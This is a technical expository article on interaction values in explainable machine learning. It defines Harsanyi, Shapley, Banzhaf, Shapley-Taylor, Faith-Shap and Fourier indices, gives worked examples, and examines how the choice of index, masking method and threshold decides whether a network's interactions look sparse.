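# Sparsity of interaction values: when most interactions among a model's input features are negligible

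## What are interaction values, and when are they called sparse?

An interaction value measures how much a set of a model's inputs, taken together, adds to the model's output beyond what the smaller sets within it already add. Game theorists devised it for situations in which players form coalitions and have to share what they earn, and machine-learning researchers now use it to explain individual predictions of neural networks. A model with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ interaction values, one for each set of inputs. According to the sparsity thesis, nearly all of these values are close to zero in a trained network, and the few exceptions account for the output.

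When a model rates a film review as positive, the usual way to explain the rating is to give each word a score. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) shows that such scores can miss the effects of words in combination. Its example is the review "Her acting never fails to impress", scored by a version of the language model BERT trained to detect sentiment. The model scores the review at +0.98, but at −0.96 once "never" is removed. "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative effect on their own, and the positive effect comes from the pair. A single score for "never" has to be a compromise between its negative effect alone and its positive effect with "fails". The paper also computes each word's Shapley value, a popular score that averages the change a word makes over the various sets of other words it could join. These values do not reveal the double negative.

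### Masking and the value function

To measure what a word or other input feature contributes, researchers have to remove it, but most networks have no input that means "nothing here". Researchers therefore mask the feature, which means replacing it with a fixed stand-in called the baseline value. For a column in a table, the baseline value is often the column's mean over the data. For a word, it can be a mask token or a fixed embedding (the vector that represents a word inside a language model). In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) mask an image patch by overwriting the corresponding block in one of the network's early layers, and they mask part of a 3D point cloud by moving its points to the centre of the object.

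Interaction values are defined for a given model, one input with features numbered $1$ to $n$, and a baseline value for each feature. For any set $S$ of features, the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and all the others are masked, meaning set to their baseline values. When $S$ contains every feature, $v(S)$ is the ordinary prediction, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output when every feature is masked. The interaction values depend on the model only through the $2^n$ values of $v$.

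The output has to be a single number, and the choice of number can determine whether two features interact. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives it; for language models, they use the log odds of the next token. Suppose a model's output is 1 with both of two features masked, 2 with only the first kept, 3 with only the second kept and 6 with both kept. The features interact, because adding their separate effects to the baseline gives only 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the output is measured as the logarithm of these numbers, the interaction is zero, because log 6 = log 2 + log 3. An interaction value therefore depends on the model, the input, the way of masking and the scale used for the output.

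### From pairs to larger sets

For two features $i$ and $j$ the interaction value is

$$I(ij) = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\varnothing).$$

Keeping $i$ alone changes the output by $v(i) - v(\varnothing)$, and keeping $j$ alone changes it by $v(j) - v(\varnothing)$. If the features acted independently, keeping both would change the output by the sum of these two amounts. $I(ij)$ is the actual change from keeping both, minus this sum. It is positive when the features reinforce each other and negative when they overlap. For example, if two words each raise the output from 0 to 1 on their own, and the output is still 1 when both are present, their interaction value is −1.

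Larger sets work the same way. Take $v(S)$ and subtract the interaction values of all the smaller sets inside $S$, including the empty one, whose value is simply $v(\varnothing)$. Writing those smaller values out in terms of $v$ gives a formula with alternating signs, the familiar inclusion and exclusion of combinatorics:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, which is also called the order of the interaction. A pair has order 2. For a triple, the formula takes the output with all three features, subtracts the three outputs with two features, adds back the three with one, and subtracts $v(\varnothing)$. (Some papers subtract $v(\varnothing)$ from every output before they start. That sets the value of the empty set to zero and changes nothing else.)

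Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces the mathematics to Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1953 that every cooperative game breaks down in exactly one way into simple games, each of which has a nonzero payoff only when all members of a particular coalition take part. The coefficients of that breakdown are the numbers $I(S)$. They are called Harsanyi interactions because John Harsanyi interpreted them as dividends that accrue to a coalition, first in 1959 and then in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963), the paper that most of the machine-learning literature cites. Kang and colleagues call the same number a Möbius coefficient. Others call it an AND interaction, because $I(S)$ enters the output only when every feature in $S$ is unmasked. Most other interaction indices are weighted sums of Harsanyi interactions.

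A model with three features is small enough to work through completely.

| Features kept | Output $v$ | Calculation | Interaction value $I$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6.05 | 6.05 − 6 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 − 0 | 0.05 |

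Feature 1 adds 1 to the output on its own, feature 2 adds 2, and the two together add a further 3. Feature 3 adds 0.05, but only when both of the others are present. The interaction values for the other three non-empty sets are 0, and all seven values sum to 6.05, the output for the complete input.

A feature's Shapley value is the total it receives when each interaction value is split equally among the features in its set. Here the Shapley values are about 2.52, 3.52 and 0.02. They also sum to 6.05, but they don't separate a feature's own effect from its interactions with other features. For example, feature 1 has a Shapley value of about 2.52, but the model outputs 1 when only feature 1 is kept.

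### Why the sum is always exact

It is no accident that the interaction values summed to the output. For every set $S$,

$$\sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T) = v(S).$$

The interaction values reproduce the model's output on the original input and on all $2^n$ masked versions of it. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this universal matching.

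The proof is short. Substitute the formula for $I(T)$ into the sum and collect the terms that contain the output $v(L)$ for some set $L$ inside $S$. That output appears once for every $T$ that lies between $L$ and $S$, with a plus sign if $T$ has an even number of features more than $L$ and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Let $d = |S| - |L|$. There are $\binom{d}{m}$ ways to add $m$ of the remaining $d$ features to $L$, so the total weight on $v(L)$ is

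$$\sum_{m=0}^{d} \binom{d}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^d.$$

This is zero whenever $d$ is at least 1, so only the term with $L = S$ remains, and its weight is 1.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) state the identity as a theorem about neural networks in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, and prove in the appendix that no other assignment of numbers to sets satisfies it. Filling in the values from the smallest set upwards shows why. The empty set must receive $v(\varnothing)$, which fixes the value for each single feature, which then fixes the value for each pair, and so on.

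By this identity, masking one feature of the complete input removes exactly the interactions that contain it. In the film review, masking "never" lowered the score from 0.98 to −0.96, so the interactions that contain "never" sum to 1.94. The word's own value is negative, so its joint effects with other words add up to more than 1.94.

The identity is not evidence about neural networks, though, because its proof doesn't depend on $v$ coming from a network, trained or untrained. Suppose $v$ takes eight values with no pattern to them: 0 for the empty set, then 4, −1 and 2 for the single features, 0, 1 and 5 for the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and −2 for all three. The interaction values of the non-empty sets, in the same order, are 4, −1, 2, −3, −5, 4 and −3. They sum to −2, as the identity requires, and none of them is small. The formula turns one list of $2^n$ numbers into another list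 of the same length, which is always long enough to encode the first. Kang and colleagues make the same point about explanations in general: with no limit on the coefficients, a perfect fit is always possible, so it isn't evidence of simplicity.

### What "sparse" means

An interaction's strength is the absolute size of its value. An interaction is significant if its strength exceeds a stated threshold and negligible otherwise. The method for setting the threshold varies between papers, and many papers use "salient" instead of "significant". Significance here is unrelated to statistical significance. A model's interactions on a given input are sparse if only a small fraction of the $2^n$ possible interactions are significant.

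The significant interactions must also reproduce the model's outputs once the rest are removed. They may not do so even if each of the others is small. With 20 features there are about a million interactions, and if each had a value of 0.001, together they would contribute more than 1,000 to the output for the complete input. In practice positive and negative values partly cancel, but the extent has to be checked. Ren, Li and colleagues therefore claim that there is a set of far fewer than $2^n$ interactions whose sums approximate the model's output $v(S)$ for every $S$.

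Such a reduced sum is a surrogate for the model. The standard measure of its faithfulness is R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs over masked inputs that the surrogate accounts for. In the three-feature example, a surrogate that keeps only the values 1, 2 and 3 reproduces seven of the eight outputs exactly and is off by 0.05 on the last, so its R-squared is 0.9999. Dropping the pair's value of 3 as well lowers R-squared to 0.56.

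With three features, there are only eight numbers, and anyone can read them all. But the number of sets grows as $2^n$. Ten features have 1,024 sets, 20 features have 1,048,576, and 100 features, a short paragraph of text, have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. At 100 model runs per second, evaluating every masked input would take about ten seconds for ten features, three hours for 20, and $4 \times 10^{20}$ years for 100. Even if all the values for 100 features were available, they would be useless as an explanation because nobody can read $10^{30}$ numbers.

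Sparsity would help with both problems if it is present. *SPEX* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding interactions among more than 1,000 features, and states that "without an underlying sparse structure, SPEX can fail." Because an algorithm of this kind assumes that the model's interactions are sparse, the evidence for sparsity has to come from somewhere else.

### Where the claim comes from

Ren, Li and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University first made the claim for neural networks, in a paper posted in 2021 and published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. Their example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". In a network that has learned the phrase, the three words should have a sizeable interaction value, and masking any one of them should remove it.

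They trained a range of fairly small networks on tables, sentences and images, computed the interaction value of every set of input features for individual inputs, and sorted the values by strength. The sorted values drop steeply and then stay close to zero. They report that 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the output of most of the networks.

Ren, Li and colleagues present exact reconstruction as a theorem and sparsity as a remark backed by experiments. Later work that cites the two together can easily obscure this difference. Zhang and colleagues keep them separate in the 2026 restatement of the thesis, where they call them fidelity and conciseness. Whether a given number of interactions is sparse also depends on how many sets of features are possible. The sorted curves in the 2023 paper cover inputs with 8 to 12 features, which have 256 to 4,096 sets. Ten interactions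 out of 4,096 is very sparse, but a hundred out of 256 would hardly count as sparse.

The original paper's sparsity claim concerns one input at a time. Pixels that form a cat's head in one picture form nothing meaningful in a picture of a bus, so each input has its own list of significant interactions. The list can be short for every input and still be very long for the model as a whole. The number of significant interactions also depends on the baseline values as well as on the network, and the paper adjusts these values within a narrow range so that fewer interactions are strong.

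### Low degree, sparse weights and sparse activations

People often mention sparsity together with low degree, which means that only small sets of features have significant interactions, but a function can have one property without the other. A function whose only non-zero interaction involves all of its 100 features is as sparse as possible but has the highest possible degree. A function of ten features with non-zero interactions on every set of up to five features has no high-order interactions, but 638 of its 1,024 interaction values are non-zero.

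Kang and colleagues separate the assumption that few interactions are non-zero from the assumption that those interactions involve few features. In their first setting, a small number of non-zero interactions may fall on any of the $2^n$ sets with equal probability, so a typical one involves about half of all the features. This is an odd picture of a language model, as they more or less acknowledge, but they use it to study how hard the problem fundamentally is. In their second setting, the non-zero interactions fall only on sets up to some small size, which limits their number when $n$ is large. With 100 features, only 5,051 of the roughly $10^{30}$ sets have at most two features, though that is still a lot for a person to read.

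Sparsity of interactions is also different from sparsity in a network's weights or activity, where most weights are zero or only a few neurons are active at a time. A linear model can have a non-zero weight on every input and still has no interactions of order 2 or higher. Even a single neuron, however, can have many interactions. If a neuron has ten equal weights and outputs 1 when at least five of its ten features are unmasked and 0 otherwise, then every set of five or more features has a non-zero interaction value. There are 638 such sets, and the strongest interaction has a strength of 126, even though the output never exceeds 1.

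Interaction values therefore reveal little about a network's internal workings, and their proponents do not claim otherwise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the interactions to the network as a whole rather than to particular neurons. Ren, Gao and colleagues go further and argue that sparse interactions arise from the task the network has learned, regardless of its architecture or how sparse its parameters or intermediate features are. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which presents another search algorithm, describes how researchers can use interaction methods to find which combinations of inputs matter, and then use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to investigate how the model computes with them.

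## Which interaction index is used, and does the choice decide what looks sparse?

The Harsanyi interaction of a set of features describes the set's effect when every other feature is masked. For the pair "never" and "fails", every other word in the review is masked. Other interaction indices describe the pair's effect in the full sentence, or its average effect over partly masked sentences, which a reader may care about more. The indices can give different values, and even different signs, for the same model and input. As a result, the interactions can be sparse under one index but not under another.

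### Interactions in context

All these indices can be built from the discrete derivative. Choose a set $S$ and a separate set $T$ of context features. Keep the context features unmasked throughout, and apply inclusion and exclusion to $S$:

$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

With an empty context this is the Harsanyi interaction $I(S)$. In the earlier three-feature example, features 1 and 2 had an interaction value of 3. With feature 3 as context, the same calculation gives 6.05 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3.05. The extra 0.05 is the interaction value of all three features together. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give the general rule:

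$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} I(S \cup L).$$

In other words, a context adds every interaction that $S$ forms with the features in it.

An index has to combine the values from many contexts into one number per set. Three conditions, called axioms, narrow the options. Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its interaction values are the sums of theirs. Symmetry means that features with identical effects on the output get identical values. The dummy axiom gives an interaction value of zero to any set that contains a feature with no effect on the output. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) recounts a proof by the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens that any index satisfying all three axioms is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $T$. By the rule above, such an index is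 also a weighted sum of the Harsanyi interactions of $S$ and its supersets (the larger sets that contain it). Indices differ in how much of each larger interaction they assign to the smaller sets inside it.

A fourth axiom, efficiency, requires the values of all non-empty sets up to a chosen maximum order to sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, where $N$ is the set of all features. The Shapley value is the only solution to the four axioms for single features, but there are many solutions for larger sets, so the designers of an index must drop an axiom or add one.

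### The main indices

**The Shapley interaction index** drops efficiency. Its formula is

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

The weights come from a random ordering. We merge the features of $S$ into one player, put this player and the remaining features in random order, and take the discrete derivative with all the features before the merged player as context. The Harsanyi interaction of a larger set $T$ containing $S$ contributes only if the other $|T|-|S|$ members of $T$ all come before the merged player, which has probability $1/(|T|-|S|+1)$.

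A recursive axiom singles out this index. For a pair, the interaction of $i$ and $j$ must equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always absent. The index therefore suits someone who already uses Shapley values and wants to know how one feature changes another's Shapley value. However, its values don't add up to the output, because the single-feature values alone already add up to it.

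**The Banzhaf interaction index** replaces the queue with coin flips. Every feature outside $S$ is kept or masked with equal probability, and the index is the average discrete derivative:

$$I_{\text{Bz}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) lists these superset weights alongside the Shapley ones. The Banzhaf index satisfies the same recursive axiom, but it replaces efficiency for single features with "2-efficiency", which means that if two features merge into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of the two old ones. The Banzhaf index is the natural choice for questions about an average over all masked inputs.

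**The Shapley-Taylor index** restores efficiency. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, start from a maximum order $\ell$ that the user chooses, such as 2 for an explanation in terms of single features and pairs. Sets smaller than $\ell$ simply get their Harsanyi interaction. Sets of size $\ell$ get

$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \frac{\ell}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}} = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{\binom{|T|}{\ell}}.$$

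Each interaction among more than $\ell$ features is thus divided equally among the sets of size $\ell$ inside it. The name refers to the Taylor series, which takes its lower-order terms from derivatives at one point and puts the rest into a remainder. Here that point is the fully masked input. The index satisfies the usual four axioms and an interaction distribution axiom, under which a pure AND of some features contributes nothing to smaller sets of those features unless they have the maximum order $\ell$. The index is the Shapley value when $\ell = 1$ and the Harsanyi interaction when $\ell = n$.

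**Faith-Shap** starts from the surrogate. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, look for the values $E(S)$, on sets of up to $\ell$ features, that best reproduce the model's outputs over masked inputs. They minimise

$$\sum_{T \subseteq N} \mu(T) \Big( v(T) - \sum_{S \subseteq T,\, |S| \le \ell} E(S) \Big)^2, \qquad \mu(T) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|T|}\,|T|\,(n-|T|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the complete input and the fully masked one, so the surrogate must match those two exactly, which is the same as requiring efficiency. Among the others, the weight is largest for inputs with nearly everything kept or nearly everything masked. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other weighted fit of this kind satisfies all four of the original axioms. In terms of Harsanyi interactions, with $s$ and $t$ for the numbers of features in $S$ and $T$, the solution is

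$$E(S) = I(S) + (-1)^{\ell-s} \sum_{T \supset S,\; t > \ell} w(s,t)\, I(T), \qquad w(s,t) = \frac{s\,\binom{\ell}{s}\,\binom{t-1}{\ell}}{(\ell+s)\,\binom{t+\ell-1}{\ell+s}}.$$

The sign in front of the sum alternates with the size of $S$, so an interaction among more features than the surrogate allows can raise the values of pairs while lowering those of single features. The index is meant to give the most faithful explanation of a given order. Tsai and colleagues applied it to a BERT sentiment model and a review containing "Never forgot this movie". "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but the pair had a value of +0.818.

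**The Fourier coefficient** comes from signal processing and the theory of Boolean functions. It measures how closely the output follows the parity of a set, meaning whether the number of its unmasked features is even or odd:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(T), \qquad v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(S).$$

Like the Harsanyi interactions, the $2^n$ Fourier coefficients reproduce every output exactly. They differ in that their parity patterns are orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different patterns averages to zero over all masked inputs. The mean squared error over masked inputs from dropping some coefficients is therefore the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. Search algorithms such as *SPEX* rely on the algebra of these patterns. Fourier coefficients are also less sensitive than Harsanyi interactions to small errors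 in the outputs.

Fourier coefficients and Banzhaf interactions are related by $I_{\text{Bz}}(S) = (-2)^{|S|} F(S)$, so exactly the same sets have non-zero values under both. But the Banzhaf interaction of a set of five features is 32 times as large in magnitude as its Fourier coefficient, so applying the same threshold to both can produce different lists of significant interactions.

### The statistical version

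Statisticians have long used functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, to split a function into effects of single features, pairs and larger sets. They write a model as $F(x) = \sum_S f_S(x)$, where each $f_S$ depends only on the features in $S$. Each $f_S$ is the model's output averaged over the features outside $S$, minus the effects of all smaller sets inside $S$.

Harsanyi interactions are computed the same way, but with masking instead of averaging. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) show that if $v(S)$ is the average output with the features in $S$ held at their actual values, then $I(S)$ exactly equals $f_S$ at that input. Masking with fixed baseline values is the special case where the average covers a single point.

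Fourier coefficients fit the same scheme. When $v$ is treated as a function of the mask, its ANOVA effects are the Fourier terms if we average over masks that keep each feature with probability one half, and the Harsanyi terms if the reference is always the fully masked input.

The method used to fill in missing features can create or remove interactions. Take the model $x_1 + x_2$, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and suppose both equal 1. With a fixed baseline, or with averages that ignore the correlation, the interaction value is 0. Another common method averages over the missing feature's distribution given the known one. If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the expected value of $x_2$ is 0.9, so the average output is 1.9. The same holds if only $x_2 = 1$ is known. The output with both known is 2, so the interaction value is 2 − 1.9 − 1.9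 = −1.8. This is nearly as large in magnitude as the output, although the model is purely additive and the interaction comes entirely from the correlation between the features.

### One function, several answers

Consider a model with three features that outputs 1 when all three are unmasked and 0 otherwise. Only the set of all three has a nonzero Harsanyi interaction value, which is 1. The other indices spread this single effect over more sets.

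| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | All three | Non-zero values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsanyi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 7 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 7 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | – | 3 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 6 |
| Fourier | −1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 8, with 1/8 for the empty set |

The table follows from the formulas. For a pair, the only superset with a non-zero Harsanyi interaction is the full set, so the Shapley interaction is 1/(3 − 2 + 1) = 1/2. Shapley-Taylor divides the full set's Harsanyi interaction among the three pairs. Only one of the eight outputs is non-zero, so every Fourier coefficient is plus or minus 1/8.

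The values of both efficient indices sum to the output of 1. Under Shapley-Taylor, three pairs have a value of 1/3 each, and under Faith-Shap, there are three values of 1/2 and three of −1/6. The seven Shapley interactions are correct but sum to 3.5, so a reader who treated them as separate contributions to the output would count the same effect several times.

So the function is as sparse as possible under the Harsanyi index, while all eight of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero. This difference depends on there being only three features. If the model has 100 features and the function is still the AND of three of them, it still has eight non-zero Fourier coefficients, but out of about $10^{30}$, so it is sparse under the Fourier transform too.

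An example from Tsai and colleagues produces a much larger disagreement. Eleven people can join a task that needs at least two of them. Each person who joins adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts $p$ because its members get in each other's way. A group of $k$ people earns $k - p\,k(k-1)/2$ if $k$ is at least 2, and nothing otherwise. With $p = 0.2$, all eleven earn 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0.

At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index is zero for every person and every pair. A lone person earns nothing, so the individual values are 0, and the 55 pairs split a total of 0 equally. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the task description. The Harsanyi interactions are non-zero for all 2,036 groups of two or more. Each pair has a value of 1.8, and each larger group has a value equal in size to its number of members, positive if that number is even and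 negative if it is odd. These large values all come from the rule that a lone person earns nothing. The rule affects only 11 of the 2,048 possible groups, but without it only 66 Harsanyi interactions would be non-zero, 11 for individuals and 55 for pairs.

The Shapley-Taylor list is empty, so it is the shortest here, but it is a poor explanation. A surrogate built from the Shapley-Taylor values predicts that five people earn 0, when they actually earn 5 − 2 = 3.

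The indices can also differ in sign. With $p = 0.1$, the pairs in this example have a value of −0.091 under Faith-Shap, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and +0.1 under Shapley-Taylor. Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar difference for the word "but" when a sentiment model scored "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Adding "but" lowers the score when all other words are masked and raises it when they are all present, and the word's Shapley value is positive. Most of the effect of "but" comes from its combination with "bad" and "enjoyable", so a measurement that masks both words excludes that part.

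### AND, OR and parity

Harsanyi interactions and Fourier coefficients both describe the value function completely, so neither is more accurate. Harsanyi interactions build the function out of ANDs, and Fourier coefficients build it out of parities. Each set of building blocks is called a basis, and a function looks sparse in a basis if it resembles that basis's building blocks. Three functions of $m$ features show the difference. AND outputs 1 if all $m$ features are unmasked, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and both output 0 otherwise. Parity outputs 1 if an even number are unmasked and −1 otherwise.

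| Function | Non-zero Harsanyi interactions | Non-zero Fourier coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 1, of strength 1 | $2^m$, each of strength $2^{-m}$ |
| OR | $2^m - 1$, each of strength 1 | $2^m$: a constant near 1 for large $m$, the rest of strength $2^{-m}$ |
| Parity | $2^m$, of strength $2^{\lvert S\rvert}$ for a set $S$ | 1, of strength 1 |

To derive the OR row, let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is unmasked and 0 if it is masked. Then OR equals $1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\cdots(1-z_m)$. For two features this is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$, with interaction values of 1, 1 and −1. For $m$ features, multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each non-empty set of features, with a coefficient of 1 or −1. An OR of ten features therefore has 1,023 Harsanyi interactions, all equally strong, even though the function can be described in one short sentence.

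A decision tree that takes masked inputs can have many Harsanyi interactions when its branches require features to be masked. Each branch specifies which features must be unmasked and which must be masked for an input to reach its end. Each "masked" condition contributes a factor $1 - z_i$ and doubles the number of Harsanyi interactions, so a branch that requires ten features to be masked has 1,024 of them.

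Parity is a worse case. One Fourier coefficient describes it completely, but its Harsanyi interaction for a set $S$ is $(-2)^{|S|}$, so the magnitudes grow with order instead of fading. For ten features, the largest magnitude is 1,024, and the magnitudes add up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, even though the function outputs only 1 or −1.

The AND of ten features has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of just under 0.001 each. With a threshold of 0.01, the count of significant coefficients would be zero, as if there were nothing to explain. A surrogate that drops them all is wrong on only one of the 1,024 masked versions of the input, but that one is the original input, whose prediction is being explained.

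Sparsity therefore depends on both the function and the basis, so the claim that a network has sparse interactions is incomplete without the index used to measure them.

The choice of index can decide whether a model looks sparse when its interactions are of high order, but it matters less when they are of low order. An AND of $m$ features expands into parities of subsets of those features, and a parity expands into ANDs of subsets, so changing between these two bases never raises the highest order. It turns each term of order $m$ into at most $2^m$ terms. A hundred interactions of order 3 or less become at most 800, however many features the model has, while a hundred of order 20 could become about 100 million. A model that is both sparse and low-degree is therefore reasonably sparse in either basis, and the choice of index mainly changes the exact number of terms.

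Even at low order, the basis can affect how well a fitting method works. The lasso, a common method, fits a surrogate to the model's outputs while penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *SPEX* reports that a lasso fit on parities of limited order is typically more faithful than Faith-Shap and its Banzhaf counterpart, which are fitted on ANDs. Up to a given order, ANDs and parities can express the same functions, so some of the gain may come from the penalty, which favours different functions in the two bases. But the methods also differ in other ways, such as how they weight the masked inputs.

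### Adding OR terms

Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of building block at once. Their surrogate, the AND-OR model, predicts the output for an input with the features in $T$ unmasked as

$$h(T) = \sum_{S} I_{\text{and}}(S)\, \mathbb{1}[S \subseteq T] + \sum_{S} I_{\text{or}}(S)\, \mathbb{1}[S \cap T \neq \varnothing].$$

The AND terms work as before, and an OR interaction enters the sum when at least one feature in $S$ is unmasked. For example, if a review contains "great", "superb" and "wonderful", any one of them may be enough to make it positive. One OR interaction can express this, whereas a model with only AND interactions needs seven.

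To fit the model, researchers first divide each output into two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) - \gamma_T.$$

The numbers $\gamma_T$, one for each masked input, can take any value. The AND interactions are the ordinary Harsanyi interactions of $v_{\text{and}}$. The OR interactions come from the same calculation run from the other end, starting with the complete input and masking features:

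$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus L).$$

The constant $v_{\text{or}}(\varnothing)$ is added to the constant term of the AND part. For any choice of the numbers $\gamma_T$, the AND and OR interactions together reproduce all $2^n$ outputs exactly. With ten features, there are 1,024 outputs and about twice as many interaction values, so the outputs alone cannot determine the division between the AND and OR parts.

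For example, the OR of two features can be divided between the AND part and the OR part in different ways. Assigning the whole output to the OR part gives one interaction, with a value of 1. Assigning it all to the AND part gives three, with values of 1, 1 and −1. Dividing it equally gives four interactions of strength 0.5. All three descriptions are exact, and the model's behaviour provides no basis for choosing between them.

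The fitting procedure therefore adds a preference. It chooses the $\gamma_T$ that minimise the total absolute strength,

$$\sum_S |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + \sum_S |I_{\text{or}}(S)|.$$

It may also change each output $v(T)$ by a small amount, up to a fixed tolerance, so that minor irregularities don't each require extra interactions. In the example, the three descriptions have total strengths of 1, 3 and 2, and the procedure picks the single OR. Minimising the number of interactions directly would be closer to the goal but much harder to compute, and minimising the sum of their absolute values tends to set many of them to zero. Because the procedure favours short descriptions, some of the sparsity in a fitted AND-OR model may come from the penalty on this sum.

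Even with the penalty, the answer is not always unique. AND and OR are the same for a single feature, so its value can go in either family. A less obvious tie occurs for the function $z_1 + z_2$, in which the features don't interact. It equals the AND of the two features plus their OR, which gives 0 + 1 with one feature unmasked and 1 + 1 with both. The function can therefore be described by two separate effects or by two pairwise interactions, each of strength 1, for a total strength of 2 either way. No description can have a lower total, because the values must add up to 2 on the complete input. The penalty therefore cannot distinguish an additive model from one with a pairwise AND and a pairwise OR. A mixture of the two descriptions scores equally well, even though it has twice as many terms.

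OR terms also help little when the output is the parity of more than a few features. Multiplying each term by the parity of all $m$ features and averaging over the $2^m$ masked inputs shows why. If an AND or OR leaves out some feature, masking or unmasking that feature flips the parity but doesn't change the term, so the average is zero. The AND of all $m$ features is non-zero on only one masked input, so its average has a size of only $2^{-m}$. The same holds for the OR of all $m$ features, which differs from a constant on only one masked input. Parity multiplied by itself averages 1, so the two terms that involve all $m$ features must have a combined strength of at least $2^m$, or 1,024 for ten features, however the output is divided between AND and OR terms.

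## Where is the line between a negligible and a significant interaction?

Interaction values computed from a real network are almost never exactly zero, so the number of significant ones depends on the threshold researchers choose. Engineers who rank the factors in an industrial experiment have the same problem. According to NIST's *|Effects| plot*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, effects often form a continuum from very large to very small, and splitting them into two groups "may seem arbitrary and severe". NIST defends the split on practical grounds, because each term must be either included in the final model or left out.

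### Three rules and six counts

Ren and colleagues set the threshold relative to the strongest interaction on the same input. In their language-model experiments, an interaction is significant if its strength exceeds 5% of that maximum. For a small network trained on a table of TV news data, they use 10%. Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold at 2% of the average absolute difference between the model's outputs for the complete and the fully masked input, taken over many inputs.

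A third approach ranks the terms by strength and keeps as many as it takes to reach a target R-squared, instead of setting a threshold. *ProxySPEX* reports sparsity this way. On film reviews and captioned images, about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of its full surrogate.

These rules can give very different counts for the same model. Suppose a value function of ten features has 1,023 Fourier coefficients besides its constant: one of strength 10, ten of 0.8, fifty of 0.45 and 962 of 0.01. Suppose also that the average gap between the outputs for the complete and fully masked inputs is 20.

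| Rule | Threshold | Significant coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10% of the strongest | 1 | 1 |
| Above 5% of the strongest | 0.5 | 11 |
| Above 0.02 × average output gap | 0.4 | 61 |
| Fewest that reach R-squared 0.90 | none | 9 |
| Fewest that reach R-squared 0.95 | none | 33 |
| Fewest that reach R-squared 0.99 | none | 56 |

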